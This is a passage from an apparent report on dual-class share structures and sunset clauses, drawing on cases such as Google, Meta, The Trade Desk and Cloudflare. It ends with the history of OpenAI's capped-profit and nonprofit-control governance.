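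But weak companies might be more likely to adopt dual-class shares. To separate cause from effect, Gompers and colleagues looked for features that made a company likely to choose unequal votes but had no other connection with its value, such as being named after a person. Using these features, they found that the effect of votes nearly disappeared, while the effect of ownership mostly remained. Adams and Ferreira doubt that the method works, since a company named after a person often has a founding family, which may affect its value in other ways. If the result is right, though, investors should worry more when a founder sells shares than when he holds shares with ten votes each.

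Masulis and colleagues used the same list to find out what insiders did with their control. They divided insiders' share of the votes by their share of the ownership, which gave an average of about 2.2 across 503 companies between 1995 and 2003. Then they estimated what happened when this ratio rose by one standard deviation, a normal amount of variation between companies:

| What they measured | Sample | Effect of the higher ratio |
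|---|---|---|
| Value to shareholders of an extra dollar of company cash | 503 companies | 8 cents lower |
| Chief executive's yearly pay | 150 companies | $1.05 million higher |
| Buyer's share price over the five days around an acquisition announcement | 410 acquisitions | about 1 percentage point lower |

The average chief executive in the pay sample earned $3.5 million, so an extra million is a large difference. The cash result is statistically weaker than the others.

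Among the quarter of acquisitions that investors liked least, the estimated chance that the company withdrew the deal was 0.6% where insiders' voting power most exceeded their ownership, compared with 9.3% where the two were closest. Only 24 companies in the whole sample withdrew a deal, so these estimates are rough. But they suggest that insiders who cannot easily be outvoted pay less attention to shareholders' objections.

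These results describe how conduct changes as the ratio rises, and they don't show that dual-class companies usually behave badly. The average acquisition in the sample raised the buyer's share price by 1.4%. The ratio can also be high either because insiders hold many votes or because they own very little. Masulis and colleagues did not claim to have established cause and effect, because they thought no credible method was available.

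A newer study is more favourable for outside investors. Anderson and colleagues (2023) followed the companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American companies, from 2001 to 2017. In 89% of the dual-class companies, a founding family held the extra votes. They found that holders of low-vote shares in these family-controlled companies earned about 2.5 percentage points a year more than investors in companies with equal votes and no controlling family. They interpret the extra return as compensation for the risk that the family will enrich itself at outside investors' expense. If they are right, the risk was real and investors were fairly paid for it. But the extra return could also come from the family's skill, and it is hard to tell from the data which explanation is correct.

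### Young companies and old ones

The founders' arguments are strongest early in a company's life, when its plans are hard to judge from outside and the founder usually owns a lot of it. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2018), in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, tested whether the benefits last. Among American companies that went public between 1980 and 2019, they matched 563 dual-class companies with single-class companies of similar size and profitability in the same industry. At the end of the listing year, the dual-class companies had an average q of 3.20, compared with 2.81 for their matches, a premium of about 14%. The premium lasted through the sixth year and then became a discount.

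The early premium seems to depend on the founder. Cremers and colleagues found it only at companies where a founder younger than 49 held a top position. This fits Page's argument that investors were betting on him and Brin, who were both about thirty when Google went public.

The later discount fits the cost-bearing test. Over the first eight years, insiders' average stake fell from 44% to 34%, while the wedge between their votes and their ownership grew from 15 to 23 percentage points. In the earlier example, their share of a loss of 10 would fall from 4.4 to 3.4. The discount in the seventh and eighth years was concentrated in companies whose wedge had widened.

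Kim and Michaely found a similar pattern among 920 dual-class companies between 1971 and 2015. Those listed for less than twelve years had a q about 9% higher than single-class companies. As they matured, their q fell by about 10% more than that of single-class companies, and their profit margins, output per worker and rate of innovation also declined relative to theirs. The decline in innovation counts against the founders' case, because control is meant mainly to protect the freedom to invest for the long term.

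They also measured how share prices moved when a company announced a change to its voting structure:

| Announcement | Young companies | Mature companies |
|---|---|---|
| Creating shares with extra votes | up 3.5% | down about 1.2% |
| Merging all shares into one class | no clear change | up 4.4% |

The top row shows that investors don't always lose from a midstream change, since creating extra votes is one. Investors in young companies seem to have thought that protecting the founder was worth it.

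Merging the classes may raise a mature company's value, but only 56 of the 373 dual-class companies that listed between 1994 and 2015 had merged them when Kim and Michaely wrote. The cost-bearing test explains why. Suppose a mature company is worth $10 billion and would gain 4.4%, or $440 million, from equal votes. A founder who owns 20% would receive $88 million of that gain, so he will refuse if control is worth more than that to him. Both research teams therefore recommend sunset clauses, which end the extra votes automatically.

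This is decent evidence for founder control in the first several years after a listing, especially when the founder is young and still owns a large stake, but much weaker evidence for control that lasts indefinitely. Page wrote that Google tried to plan over three to five years, which is less time than the average premium took to disappear.

### Do founders with extra votes stay longer?

If founders mainly want to keep their jobs, chief executives at dual-class companies should stay longer. Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025) compared 79 dual-class companies backed by venture capital with similar single-class ones. Adams and Ferreira report that in that sample, the typical chief executive lasted 5.6 years after listing at the dual-class companies and 4.4 years at the others. But the whole difference came from takeovers, because 32% of the single-class companies were acquired, compared with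 16% of the dual-class companies. Boards replaced chief executives at nearly the same rate in both groups, about 7% a year, and poor performance accounted for a similar share of departures. Adams and Ferreira found no difference in tenure in their own, larger sample, which includes 466 dual-class companies that listed between 2000 and 2025.

This is evidence against the simplest version of the entrenchment story. But it does not show that founders gave up control, because a controlling shareholder need not be the chief executive. When Google listed, Schmidt was chief executive, but Page and Brin had the votes. A founder can hire and later replace a chief executive while remaining in charge. Probably few of these companies had a removal lock like SpaceX's, since Bebchuk called it uncommon.

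Some economists argue that unequal votes could even make it easier to replace a founder. If every share has one vote, a better manager who wants control has to buy about half of the shares from a founder who knows much more about what they are worth. The founder can use that knowledge to hold out for a high price, and the sale may fall through. If the founder's shares carry ten votes each, the buyer needs only about a tenth of the company, so there is less to disagree about.

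The argument works only if the buyer gets the votes along with the shares, and under most founder charters the extra votes lapse on a sale. Bauguess, Slovin and Sushka (2012) offer the argument some support from an earlier period. They studied 142 American companies that switched to unequal votes between 1978 and 1998, and about half had been taken over by 2004, the same rate as at comparable companies. But these were mostly mature companies in which families already held large stakes. The lower takeover rate that Aran and colleagues found comes from young, founder-led technology companies, so it is the better guide to companies like Google.

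### Why the studies can't settle the question

The record is hard to interpret mainly because companies choose their own voting structure. A founder who plans a risky ten-year project has a reason to ask for extra votes, while one who hopes to sell the company in five years does not. If the first company is worth less ten years later, the cause may be the project rather than the votes.

The early premium has a similar problem. When investors are eager to invest in a company, its founder can get both a high price and extra votes, so the votes needn't have raised the price. Cremers and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Aggarwal and colleagues (2022) found evidence that bargaining power matters, as Adams and Ferreira describe. Founder-controlled dual-class companies grew from 3% of American listings in 1994–2006 to 19% in 2017–2019, and they were more common in industries where private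 investors had more money to spend. Founders who could easily raise money elsewhere could demand more from public investors.

Kim and Michaely tried to reduce these problems by tracking the same companies over time and matching companies that had a similar q when they listed. The later decline remained, which makes it more credible than the early premium. But companies with a similar q at listing can still have founders with very different plans.

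Adams and Ferreira note that it isn't obvious why founders with bargaining power ask for control instead of a higher price. A founder who makes that choice must value control a great deal. He may want to keep his position, or he may believe that only he will carry out the plan properly, and the studies can't distinguish between these motives.

Dual-class companies have also changed. In the 1990s, many were family businesses, media groups or divisions that a parent company had listed separately. Today they are mostly technology companies led by their founders. Adams and Ferreira called the evidence on value inconclusive in 2008, and still do after reviewing nearly two more decades of research.

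Even a perfect study of this kind would measure only what founder control does for shareholders, but Google's founders claimed more than that. Page wrote that the company had a responsibility to the world and that the dual-class structure "helps ensure that this responsibility is met". Suppose one founder uses his extra votes to refuse to burn a dirtier fuel, as in Hart and Zingales's example, which costs the company 10 and saves its neighbours 30 in medical bills. Another founder uses his votes to buy a rival he has always wanted to own, which also costs his company 10 but helps nobody else. Tobin's q would fall by the same amount in both cases.

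## Do sunset clauses end founder control?

The valuation studies' results are most favorable to founder control in about the first six years after a listing. A sunset clause is meant to keep that early benefit and avoid the later drawbacks by ending a founder's special voting rights at a set date, when a specified event happens, or when his stake falls below a set level. His supervoting shares then become ordinary one-vote shares, so he keeps his part of the profits and loses only the extra votes.

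### What sets off a sunset

For *Sunrise, Sunset*, Winden (2018) read the charters of 139 American dual-class companies, the newest of which listed in 2017. The table shows the number of clauses he found, and a company can appear in more than one row.

| What ends the extra votes | Companies, out of 139 |
|---|---|
| A set number of years passes | 25 |
| Supervoting shares fall below a set fraction of all shares | 48 |
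| Supervoting shares, or the founder's holding of them, fall below a set level | 19 |
| The holder or the founder dies | 48 |
| The founder stops running the company | 3 |

Date clauses last from five to twenty-eight years. Seven years was the usual term until 2017, when several companies chose ten. Only 3% of the companies had a date clause before 2010, compared with 35% of those that listed between 2010 and 2017.

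Most death clauses convert only the dead holder's shares, but in eight companies the founder's death ends the whole dual-class structure. Some clauses have gaps. At the online games company Zynga, founder Mark Pincus's death would have converted the shares he held himself, but shares he had already moved into trusts or similar vehicles would have kept their extra votes.

Despite his contractual vetoes, Ken Moelis also accepted the strictest departure clause in the survey. His shares lose their extra votes if he breaks his promise to give the bank most of his working time or is convicted of certain felonies.

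Transfer clauses, which convert shares when the holder sells them, spread after Google's listing in 2004. Before then, 30 of the 50 companies let holders pass on their extra votes freely, compared with 14 of 84 afterwards.

Even so, 74 of the 139 companies had no sunset that could realistically take effect. The proportion was 80% among companies that listed before 2000 and 40% among later ones. Sunsets kept spreading until at least 2022, especially at smaller companies (Berger, Fisch and Davidoff Solomon, 2023, *Extending Dual Class Stock*). The newest listing counts cover only unequal votes, not sunsets. Adams and Ferreira found unequal votes in about 10% of new American listings in 2000 and 35% in 2025. The Council of Institutional Investors reports a similar figure, a third of the companies that listed in 2025 (cited in Mayer Brown, *House Bill Would Deliver Class-Level Transparency On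 Proxy Votes*).

### How much control is left at an ownership trigger

A founder may still have most of his power when an ownership trigger takes effect. Suppose he holds all of the ten-vote shares and no others. The vote formula gives his share of the votes just before the clause converts his shares. Just afterwards, his share of the votes equals his share of the company.

| Trigger, as a share of the company | Votes just before | Votes just after |
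|---|---|---|
| 25% | 76.9% | 25% |
| 10% | 52.6% | 10% |
| 5% | 34.5% | 5% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 1% |

More than half of the clauses that compare supervoting shares with all shares set the threshold at 10%. A founder with ten-vote shares would lose his majority at 9.1% even without the clause, so the clause ends it less than one percentage point early. Its main effect is to remove the large minority vote he would otherwise have kept for years.

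With a 5% trigger, the founder still has 34.5% of the votes when he owns only a twentieth of the company. He can no longer win every vote by himself, but many small shareholders don't vote, so he wins an ordinary contest even if every other voter opposes him, as long as fewer than about 53% of the other votes are cast.

The table also shows why a founder would try hard to stay above the threshold. At 5%, one more sale would cut his share of the vote by nearly 30 percentage points. Even if he stops selling, the company may push him below the threshold by issuing new shares. If the clause counts only voting shares, the company can issue non-voting ones without moving him closer to the threshold.

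### Should every dual-class charter have an expiry date?

Bebchuk, who objected to SpaceX's removal lock, made the best-known case for expiry dates with Kobi Kastiel in a 2017 article, *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*. They argued that a founder's special contribution tends to shrink as his company and its markets change, while the cost of his control grows as he sells shares. By the cost-bearing test, he has little reason to correct this himself. They wanted charters to end unequal votes after a fixed period unless shareholders unconnected with the founder voted to keep them.

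Robert Jackson, then a commissioner at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), presented data supporting this argument in a February 2018 speech at Berkeley, where he compared control without an end date to royalty (Jackson, 2018). His staff had examined 157 dual-class listings from the previous fifteen years, 71 with sunset provisions and 86 without, according to IAS Plus' *SEC commissioner calls for curb on dual-class ‘forever’ shares* (2018). The two groups' valuations diverged over time, and seven or more years after listing, the companies without sunsets traded at a significant discount to the others.

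This fits the findings of Cremers and colleagues, but it is weak evidence of what a sunset does. A founder who agrees to give up his votes may run his company differently from one who refuses, and investors may be pricing that difference. The older group was also probably small, since Winden's survey has only 24 companies that listed between 2003 and 2010. Jackson's staff described the analysis as preliminary in the SEC's *Data Appendix to “The Case Against Corporate Royalty”* and published the data so that others could check it.

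Large investors had already taken Bebchuk's side. Winden recounts that in January 2017 a group of institutions managing $17 trillion adopted principles that call on boards to phase out unequal votes "at the appropriate time". The Council of Institutional Investors went further and asked Nasdaq to refuse new dual-class listings without a sunset of seven years or less. The other shareholders could vote to extend that period by up to seven years. In a 2026 letter to SpaceX, the Council asked for much the same. But Berger and colleagues point out that institutions that object to dual-class shares keep buying them.

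Opponents of a mandatory sunset date accept that some founders stay too long but doubt that anyone can pick the right year in advance. The R Street Institute's letter to Nasdaq, *Time-Based Sunsets and the Problem of Early Unifications of Dual-Class-Share Structures*, warned against merging the share classes while the founder's control still benefits the company. Sharfman (2019) replied directly to Bebchuk and Kastiel in *The Undesirability of Mandatory Time-Based Sunsets in Dual Class Share Structures*.

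Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2019), in *The Problem of Sunsets*, added that a fixed date creates moral hazard by giving the founder a reason to behave badly as it approaches. Suppose his votes lapse in two years, and he must choose between a project that pays 10 next year and another that pays 30 in five years. With lasting control he would choose the second. With a sunset, he may choose the first because a quick profit might persuade shareholders to keep him, or he may sell the company while he can still decide who buys it. An expiry date can therefore bring back the short-term pressure that founder control was supposed to remove.

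Berger and colleagues describe a related problem at the time of listing. A founder who doesn't know whether the courts will let him extend his control has a reason to ask for a longer term than he needs. They propose that the charter itself set out when and how an extension may happen, for example by requiring certain financial results or the founder's continued commitment to the company.

These are good objections to rigid dates, but nobody in this debate has measured how founders behave in the last years of a term, so the size of the problem is unknown. The moral hazard argument is also weaker against other kinds of sunset, such as those triggered by the founder's death, which he can't easily time. Moore, writing in the *William & Mary Business Law Review*, prefers clauses tied to transfers, which leave the founder in control until he passes on his shares. But a founder who never sells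 would keep his extra votes for life, which is most of what Bebchuk and Kastiel objected to.

### Google in 2012 and Facebook in 2016

Page and Brin faced no sunset date, but their control was eroding as Google issued shares to staff and they sold some of their own. In April 2012, Google announced a split that would give shareholders one non-voting Class C share for every share they held. A committee of outside directors negotiated the plan with the founders before shareholders voted on it.

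Shareholders sued in Delaware before Google could distribute the new stock, arguing that it would let the founders raise money and pay staff without losing control while the other shareholders got nothing in return. Google settled, and the court approved the deal in October 2013. According to CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares*, Google promised to compensate Class C holders if their shares traded more than 1% below the voting shares over the first year. That gap is roughly the market value of a vote. Google distributed the shares in April 2014 and concluded in 2015 that it owed the holders money.

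Under the free-contracting defence, investors should be paid for losing votes, and the settlement set a price for the votes they lost. However, Google paid it, so Page and Brin bore the cost only through their own shares, and they kept the control they had wanted.

Mark Zuckerberg's plan was more ambitious. In late 2015, he and his wife pledged to give away 99% of their Facebook shares during their lives, which would normally have cost him control. In 2016, Facebook proposed to issue two non-voting shares for every existing share. He could then have sold or given away two-thirds of his stake without losing any votes.

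A committee of three directors bargained with Zuckerberg over the terms, and he accepted several limits in return. According to Winden, Zuckerberg's supervoting shares would have become ordinary shares if he resigned from his leading roles or the company dismissed him for cause. Cause covered only deliberate acts that did demonstrable harm to the company, and he would have had sixty days' notice and a hearing before the independent directors. The whole structure would have ended three years after his death.

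Shareholders sued over the plan and obtained evidence that badly damaged the committee's credibility. During the negotiations, one member, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, had texted Zuckerberg about the committee's concerns and advised him on how to answer them. Facebook withdrew the plan in September 2017, shortly before Zuckerberg was due to testify. He said the share price had risen so much that he could fund his philanthropy and still keep control for twenty years or more.

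The lawsuit prevented a large increase in the gap between Zuckerberg's voting power and his ownership stake, but shareholders also lost the proposed sunsets, which were part of the same package. Facebook's charter still had no clause that ended his extra votes if he died or left.

### Meta tries again

Facebook, now called Meta, proposed a similar plan in October 2026, nine years into Zuckerberg's twenty. Each shareholder would receive one non-voting share for each share held. Meta expects to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion this year on data centres and other equipment as it competes in AI. It argued that borrowing on that scale could harm its credit rating. The new class would let Meta sell stock, buy companies and, in the words of *Meta’s new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI* (Hoffman, 2026), recruit AI stars without diluting Zuckerberg's control.

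Zuckerberg owned 13.4% of Meta and held 60.6% of its votes, according to CNA. He told the special committee that he would not support a large sale of stock that reduced his voting control. The committee asked for sunsets that would take effect if he died, became disabled or left, or if his stake fell substantially. He refused to support those too. His agreement with Meta lets him sell a fifth of his new shares immediately and restricts sales of the rest. Selling that fifth would lower his stake to about 12.1% and leave his votes unchanged.

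Zuckerberg also had a personal reason to want shares that he could sell. California was about to vote on a one-off 5% tax on billionaires, and *Mark Zuckerberg's California wealth tax deal, explained* (Geo News, 2026) linked the plan to his potential tax bill. Class A shareholders had no vote on the change, because Zuckerberg could approve it alone. Some of them sued, and the court set a hearing for January (Rutz, 2026, *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court*).

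In 2016, Zuckerberg agreed that his extra votes would end on his death or departure, in exchange for non-voting shares. In 2026, he was getting the shares without those limits. A wish to keep his job doesn't easily explain why he refused a death clause, since it could not have removed him while he was alive. He may want to choose who controls Meta after him, or he may have rejected the committee's package as a whole without thinking much about that clause.

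### Clauses that ran out and a clause that moved

Some sunsets take effect as written. Winden found four date-based clauses that had done so by the time he wrote. The steakhouse chain Texas Roadhouse moved to equal votes per share in 2009, five years after listing. The discount-voucher company Groupon, whose founders had 150 votes per share, did the same in 2016, also after five years. The chip designer MaxLinear followed in 2017, after seven years. Rockwell Automation, an older industrial company, had converted in 1997. Yelp, the review site, reached its 10% ownership trigger in 2016, three years before its seven-year sunset date.

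The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, did the opposite twice. Its charter converted all ten-vote Class B shares if they fell below 10% of total shares. The figures below come from Berger and colleagues, one of whom works at the law firm that represented the founder, Jeff Green. By March 2020, Class B had fallen to 11.2%, and new shares for employees were likely to push it below 10% within about a year even if Green stopped selling. Conversion would have cut his share of the votes from about 55% to roughly 10%.

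A committee of independent directors negotiated with Green and agreed to replace the ownership trigger with a new clause. His extra votes would end after five years, or earlier if he stopped being chief executive, and Class A shareholders received some additional rights. The amendments needed two-thirds of all votes and, separately, a majority of the Class A votes, according to The Trade Desk (2020). The company adjourned the first meeting to talk to more shareholders. On 22 December 2020, 52% of the shares unconnected with Green were voted in favour.

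A pension fund sued, arguing that no independent director acting in good faith would extend a founder's control just as outside shareholders were about to be free of it. The Delaware judge ruled against the fund, reasoning that a director could honestly believe founder control was best for the company, and that the court's job was to examine the process rather than the merits of the bargain.

The new sunset date was December 2025. In November 2024, shareholders approved a move from Delaware to Nevada, as TipRanks' *Trade Desk stockholders approve reincorporation to Nevada* reported, and the company told them the sunset date would stay the same. The following summer, it asked them to move the date to 22 December 2035. The board cited strategic flexibility and long-term leadership under Green, according to Quartr's *The Trade Desk (TTD) Proxy Filing summary* (2025). Grogan-Fenn (2025), in *Double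 Trouble*, pointed out that the company had combined the extension with an unrelated waiver of jury trials, so shareholders could not vote on either separately. They approved the package on 16 September 2025, three months before the sunset was due.

The first extension was a real bargain, because outside shareholders could have rejected it and nearly did. The second is harder to defend on those grounds, because the five-year limit was what they had received for giving up the ownership trigger. A founder who started with a clause that would have ended his control in about 2021 can now keep it until 2035.

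### Founders who gave up control

Founders can convert their shares whenever they like, and a few do. In 2018, Pincus converted all of his supervoting Zynga shares into ordinary ones, which cut his share of the votes from about 70% to about 10%. He had already stepped down as chief executive, and no clause required him to give up the votes.

Others have been paid to give up control. Winden reports that when the electrical equipment maker Hubbell merged its two share classes in 2015, holders of its high-vote shares received $200 million. At the property company Forest City in 2017, they received 1.31 ordinary shares for each high-vote share. Both companies were many decades old, so the people who gave up control were not young founders with an unfinished plan.

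Paying a founder to accept equal votes can leave both him and the other shareholders better off. Suppose the earlier founder, whose 20% stake would bring him $88 million of a $440 million gain from equal votes, values control at $150 million. If the company also pays him $78 million, he bears a fifth of that cost through his own shares and comes out slightly ahead, while the other shareholders gain about $290 million. Winden thinks such payments are appropriate, because investors who bought low-vote shares at a discount and later demand equal votes are asking for something they never paid for. That is reasonable if the charter promised permanent control, but if it contained a sunset, the founder has already sold his control over the years after the sunset.

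### Does a limit the founder writes bind him?

A founder with most of the votes can choose the board and pass a charter amendment, so under Delaware's default rules alone he could delete his own sunset clause the day before it takes effect. The stock exchanges' rule against reducing existing shareholders' voting rights did not stop The Trade Desk from twice extending its sunset.

The main protection has come from judges. If a controlling shareholder gets a benefit from the company that others don't share, a Delaware court can ask whether the deal was fair. A company could avoid that inquiry by getting approval from both an independent committee and a majority of the unconnected shareholders, which is why Green needed his 52%. In 2025, Delaware's legislature made either approval enough, unless the controlling shareholder is taking the company private (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Lessons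 On Director Independence From In Re Cloudflare*, 2026). A founder in Green's position at a Delaware company could skip the shareholder vote and rely on a committee.

The founders of the internet security company Cloudflare, Matthew Prince and Michelle Zatlyn, held 60% of the votes in 2021 and 50.3% in June 2026. At the usual rate of decline, they would have lost their majority by December. Their proposed share restructuring would have let them sell billions of dollars of stock and keep control. The company argued that this was a fair way to keep its longtime leaders engaged (Rutz, 2026, *Cloudflare Investors Seek Block On Founder Control Plan*).

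The committee that approved the plan met eighteen times in six months, with its own lawyers and bankers. But according to National Law Review's *In re Cloudflare*, shareholders found that committee members, founders and friendly directors had exchanged Signal messages that deleted themselves, some after a single day, although lawyers had warned them to expect a lawsuit. The shareholders also found bankers' notes about a need to "figure out the narrative". Once Prince said he loved one of the possible structures, the committee stopped pursuing the others.

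In October 2026, Vice Chancellor Laster, who had also decided the Moelis case, temporarily blocked the plan. The company won every argument about the wording of the new law, including whether two committee members with social ties to Prince were independent, but it lost because shareholders had shown a reasonable chance of proving that the committee had not acted in good faith. In November, Laster cleared the way for an immediate appeal. *Del. Judge Backs Cloudflare Appeal Over Founder Control* (Rutz, 2026) reported that the state's highest court may now consider whether the old test of good faith survives the 2025 law. If the test does not survive, a committee that is more careful about what it writes in its messages could probably approve almost any extension.

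*Cloudflare Ruling Leaves Founder-Control Plans On Thin Ice* (Lehot, 2026) compared founder control to an ice cube, which is biggest on the day of the listing. The comparison fits control that nobody renews, and sales and new share issues had nearly ended founder control at Cloudflare and The Trade Desk. But founders with a majority can see the loss coming years in advance, while they still have the votes to act.

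How well a clause binds a founder also depends on who can trigger it. He chooses whether to sell, so transfer clauses and limits on his own sales mostly take effect only by his choice. A departure clause has the same weakness if, as at SpaceX, nobody can remove him without his consent. Death clauses are stronger, provided they cover shares held in trusts. A date clause takes effect whatever the founder does, unless somebody amends it, so he must at least ask publicly if he wants more time.

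Most charters lack a rule that the founder cannot amend the sunset without the consent of the people it protects. The Council's proposal that each class must approve an extension would add one, and a time limit on anyone's authority over an AI would need a similar rule. Without it, a sunset is closer to the founder's prediction, made when he was selling the shares, of what he would want later. Green wanted more time when his first limit approached and again when the second did. Zuckerberg accepted limits when he needed a committee's agreement and a plan that could survive in court. Ten years later he turned down much the same limits, and the committee recommended the new shares anyway.

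## How did OpenAI's capped-profit structure and nonprofit control hold up?

Green and Zuckerberg could loosen their own limits because they held most of the votes, but OpenAI's founders gave themselves no extra votes. They put OpenAI under a nonprofit board that investors could not replace and limited how much money anyone could make from the company. By the end of 2025, the board had lost a fight with the chief executive, and OpenAI had dropped the limit on profits. The nonprofit still appoints the company's directors, largely because two state attorneys general insisted on it.

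### The 2019 structure

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit, a corporation that has no shareholders and whose directors choose their own successors. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, quote the founders' promise to develop AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Donations did not cover the costs. In March 2019, OpenAI announced that it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff (OpenAI, 2019). It said it knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise the money and still serve its mission, so it designed a new one.

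OpenAI kept its nonprofit and created a for-profit partnership controlled by the nonprofit's board. The partnership, later a limited liability company, employed most of the staff and could sell stakes to investors. Investors and employees shared in its profits but did not manage it, and they signed agreements accepting that the mission came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of the directors could hold stakes at one time, and only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including any payout.

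The capped-profit structure limited each investor's return to a multiple of the money they put in, set at 100 for the first round. TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, which would reach the cap at $1 billion. If that investment earned $5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $4 billion. If it earned $800 million, the investor would keep all of it.

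Later investors negotiated their own caps. According to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman apparently said in 2021 that the multiple was in "single digits now". By 2023, OpenAI had changed the rules so that the first investors' cap would rise over time.

Altman explained the cap's purpose by saying that a successful OpenAI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", which he thought no single group of investors should have. Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism, quotes the remark. (In physics, a light cone is everything that a signal sent now could ever reach.) The cap would have no effect if OpenAI became an ordinary successful company, but it would send most of the money to a charity if OpenAI became the most valuable company in history.

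A separate rule covered artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. As *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* recounts, OpenAI promised that licences to AGI would benefit the nonprofit and the rest of humanity rather than investors. OpenAI's published rules let the nonprofit's board decide when the company had reached AGI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, committed up to $13 billion in all and owned 49% of the for-profit arm, but its licences covered only pre-AGI technology. A board whose members mostly had no financial stake could therefore cut off OpenAI's largest investor from the company's most valuable product.

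OpenAI's founders gave up much more control than the founders of Google and Facebook did in their charters. Three of the eight directors in 2019 were founders who worked at OpenAI, so the other five could outvote them. If founders' charters are a clue to what they want, OpenAI's is some of the best evidence that they wanted to protect a purpose.

### The board dismisses Altman

By November 2023, the board had shrunk to six. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked at the company. The three outsiders were Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, Tasha McCauley of the RAND Corporation, and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive. They needed a fourth vote for a majority to remove Altman, and Sutskever joined them.

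On 17 November, the directors told Altman on a video call that they had removed him as chief executive and as a director. In a public statement, they accused him of not being "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Fried and Reiter think the directors acted at least partly because they believed he was turning research into products too quickly and without telling them enough. They had learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened. Altman had also clashed with Toner over a paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's, and personal friction may have mattered too.

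Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did. It promised to keep working with OpenAI, then privately pressed for Altman's return, as did other investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One director replied that destroying the company "could be consistent with the board's mission". The director was probably right under the documents that investors had signed.

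On 19 November, the board appointed a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, and told staff that it stood by its decision. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman, who had resigned in protest, would lead a new AI research team there. The next day, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless Altman returned and the board resigned. Sutskever signed it and said publicly that he regretted his part in dismissing Altman. On 22 November, the board gave in and reinstated Altman as chief executive. Every director except D'Angelo left, two new directors joined him, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

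### Formal power and power in fact

Reversing the board's dismissal of Altman did not require changing any rules. The directors had the legal authority to dismiss him, and neither Microsoft nor the employees had a vote, but OpenAI could not operate without either of them.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls such people and firms "superstakeholders" because they supply something a company can't replace and also own part of its future profits. Microsoft supplied computers as well as money. Altman had once said that if Microsoft cut OpenAI off from its servers, the company's work would be effectively paralysed. The employees' skills were scarce enough that another company would hire them at once, and their pay included equity. After the dismissal, investors who had planned to buy some of that equity started to withdraw and to consider valuing it at zero. Three months after Altman's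 return, Thrive bought employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. An employee whose shares were worth $1 million at the earlier price could sell them for about $2.8 million. Employees therefore had a strong financial reason to sign the letter, even if they didn't dislike the nonprofit board.

Even a director who cared only about the mission had a reason to give in. The board controlled OpenAI but could not stop its employees from leaving. If she held firm and they left, they would build much the same technology inside Microsoft, with no nonprofit above them and no cap on profits. If she resigned, OpenAI's structure would survive under new directors.

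The OpenAI employees who threatened to leave for Microsoft after the board fired Sam Altman in 2023 might not have gone. Signing a letter was easy, and Microsoft would have had to match a great deal of equity. The board gave in before their threat was tested.

Altman had no supervoting shares, no veto and no formal protection against removal, and under OpenAI's rules he apparently held no equity at the time. He still proved about as hard to remove as Musk would be at SpaceX. A charter can therefore greatly understate a founder's control when his staff and suppliers would leave with him. Founders who accept strict formal limits may also give up less than they seem to, whether or not they realize it when they sign.

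### The first restructuring plan

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that it would replace the structure with "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. OpenAI would remove the profit cap, and the nonprofit would keep a significant stake but lose control. At least part of the pressure came from investors, since the Japanese investment group SoftBank had made new funding conditional on removing the cap. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* raised the question of whether OpenAI would owe investors $26.6 billion if it failed to make the change.

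An ordinary company could have done all this with a board vote and a shareholder vote. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so under Delaware law the state's attorney general represents its beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in that state. Either attorney general could have sued to stop the plan.

In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. The Not For Private Gain campaign, which former OpenAI employee Page Hedley helped organise, also urged Bonta and Delaware's attorney general to block OpenAI's restructuring plan. Experts told Obsolete that the legal argument was that a charity may restructure in this way only if the change serves its mission better than the existing arrangement. Luigi Zingales,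 one of the two economists behind the idea of amoral drift, argued that capping investors' returns at 100 times their investment did not really limit OpenAI's ability to raise money, and that the real purpose of the change was to override the duty to benefit humanity.

OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its mission and plans. OpenAI also told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its nonprofit governance, according to Obsolete. That claim deserves more weight than Zingales gave it, because later investors had much lower caps than the first ones. OpenAI's value rose about 17-fold, from $29 billion in 2023 to the $500 billion implied by the October 2025 deal, so anyone who invested at the 2023 price with a cap below 10 times their investment would already have passed it.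 Investors who could buy uncapped shares in a rival had a good reason to object.

In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The cap would still go.

### The terms of October 2025

Both officials agreed in late October 2025 not to oppose the revised plan. Delaware's review took a year, and the state hired its own financial adviser, Moelis & Company, the bank whose founder's veto rights led to the earlier court case. The table shows the old and new structures side by side, based on Fried and Reiter's comparison and the terms OpenAI announced.

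| | From 2019 | From October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| For-profit arm | Partnership, then limited liability company | Public benefit corporation |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped |
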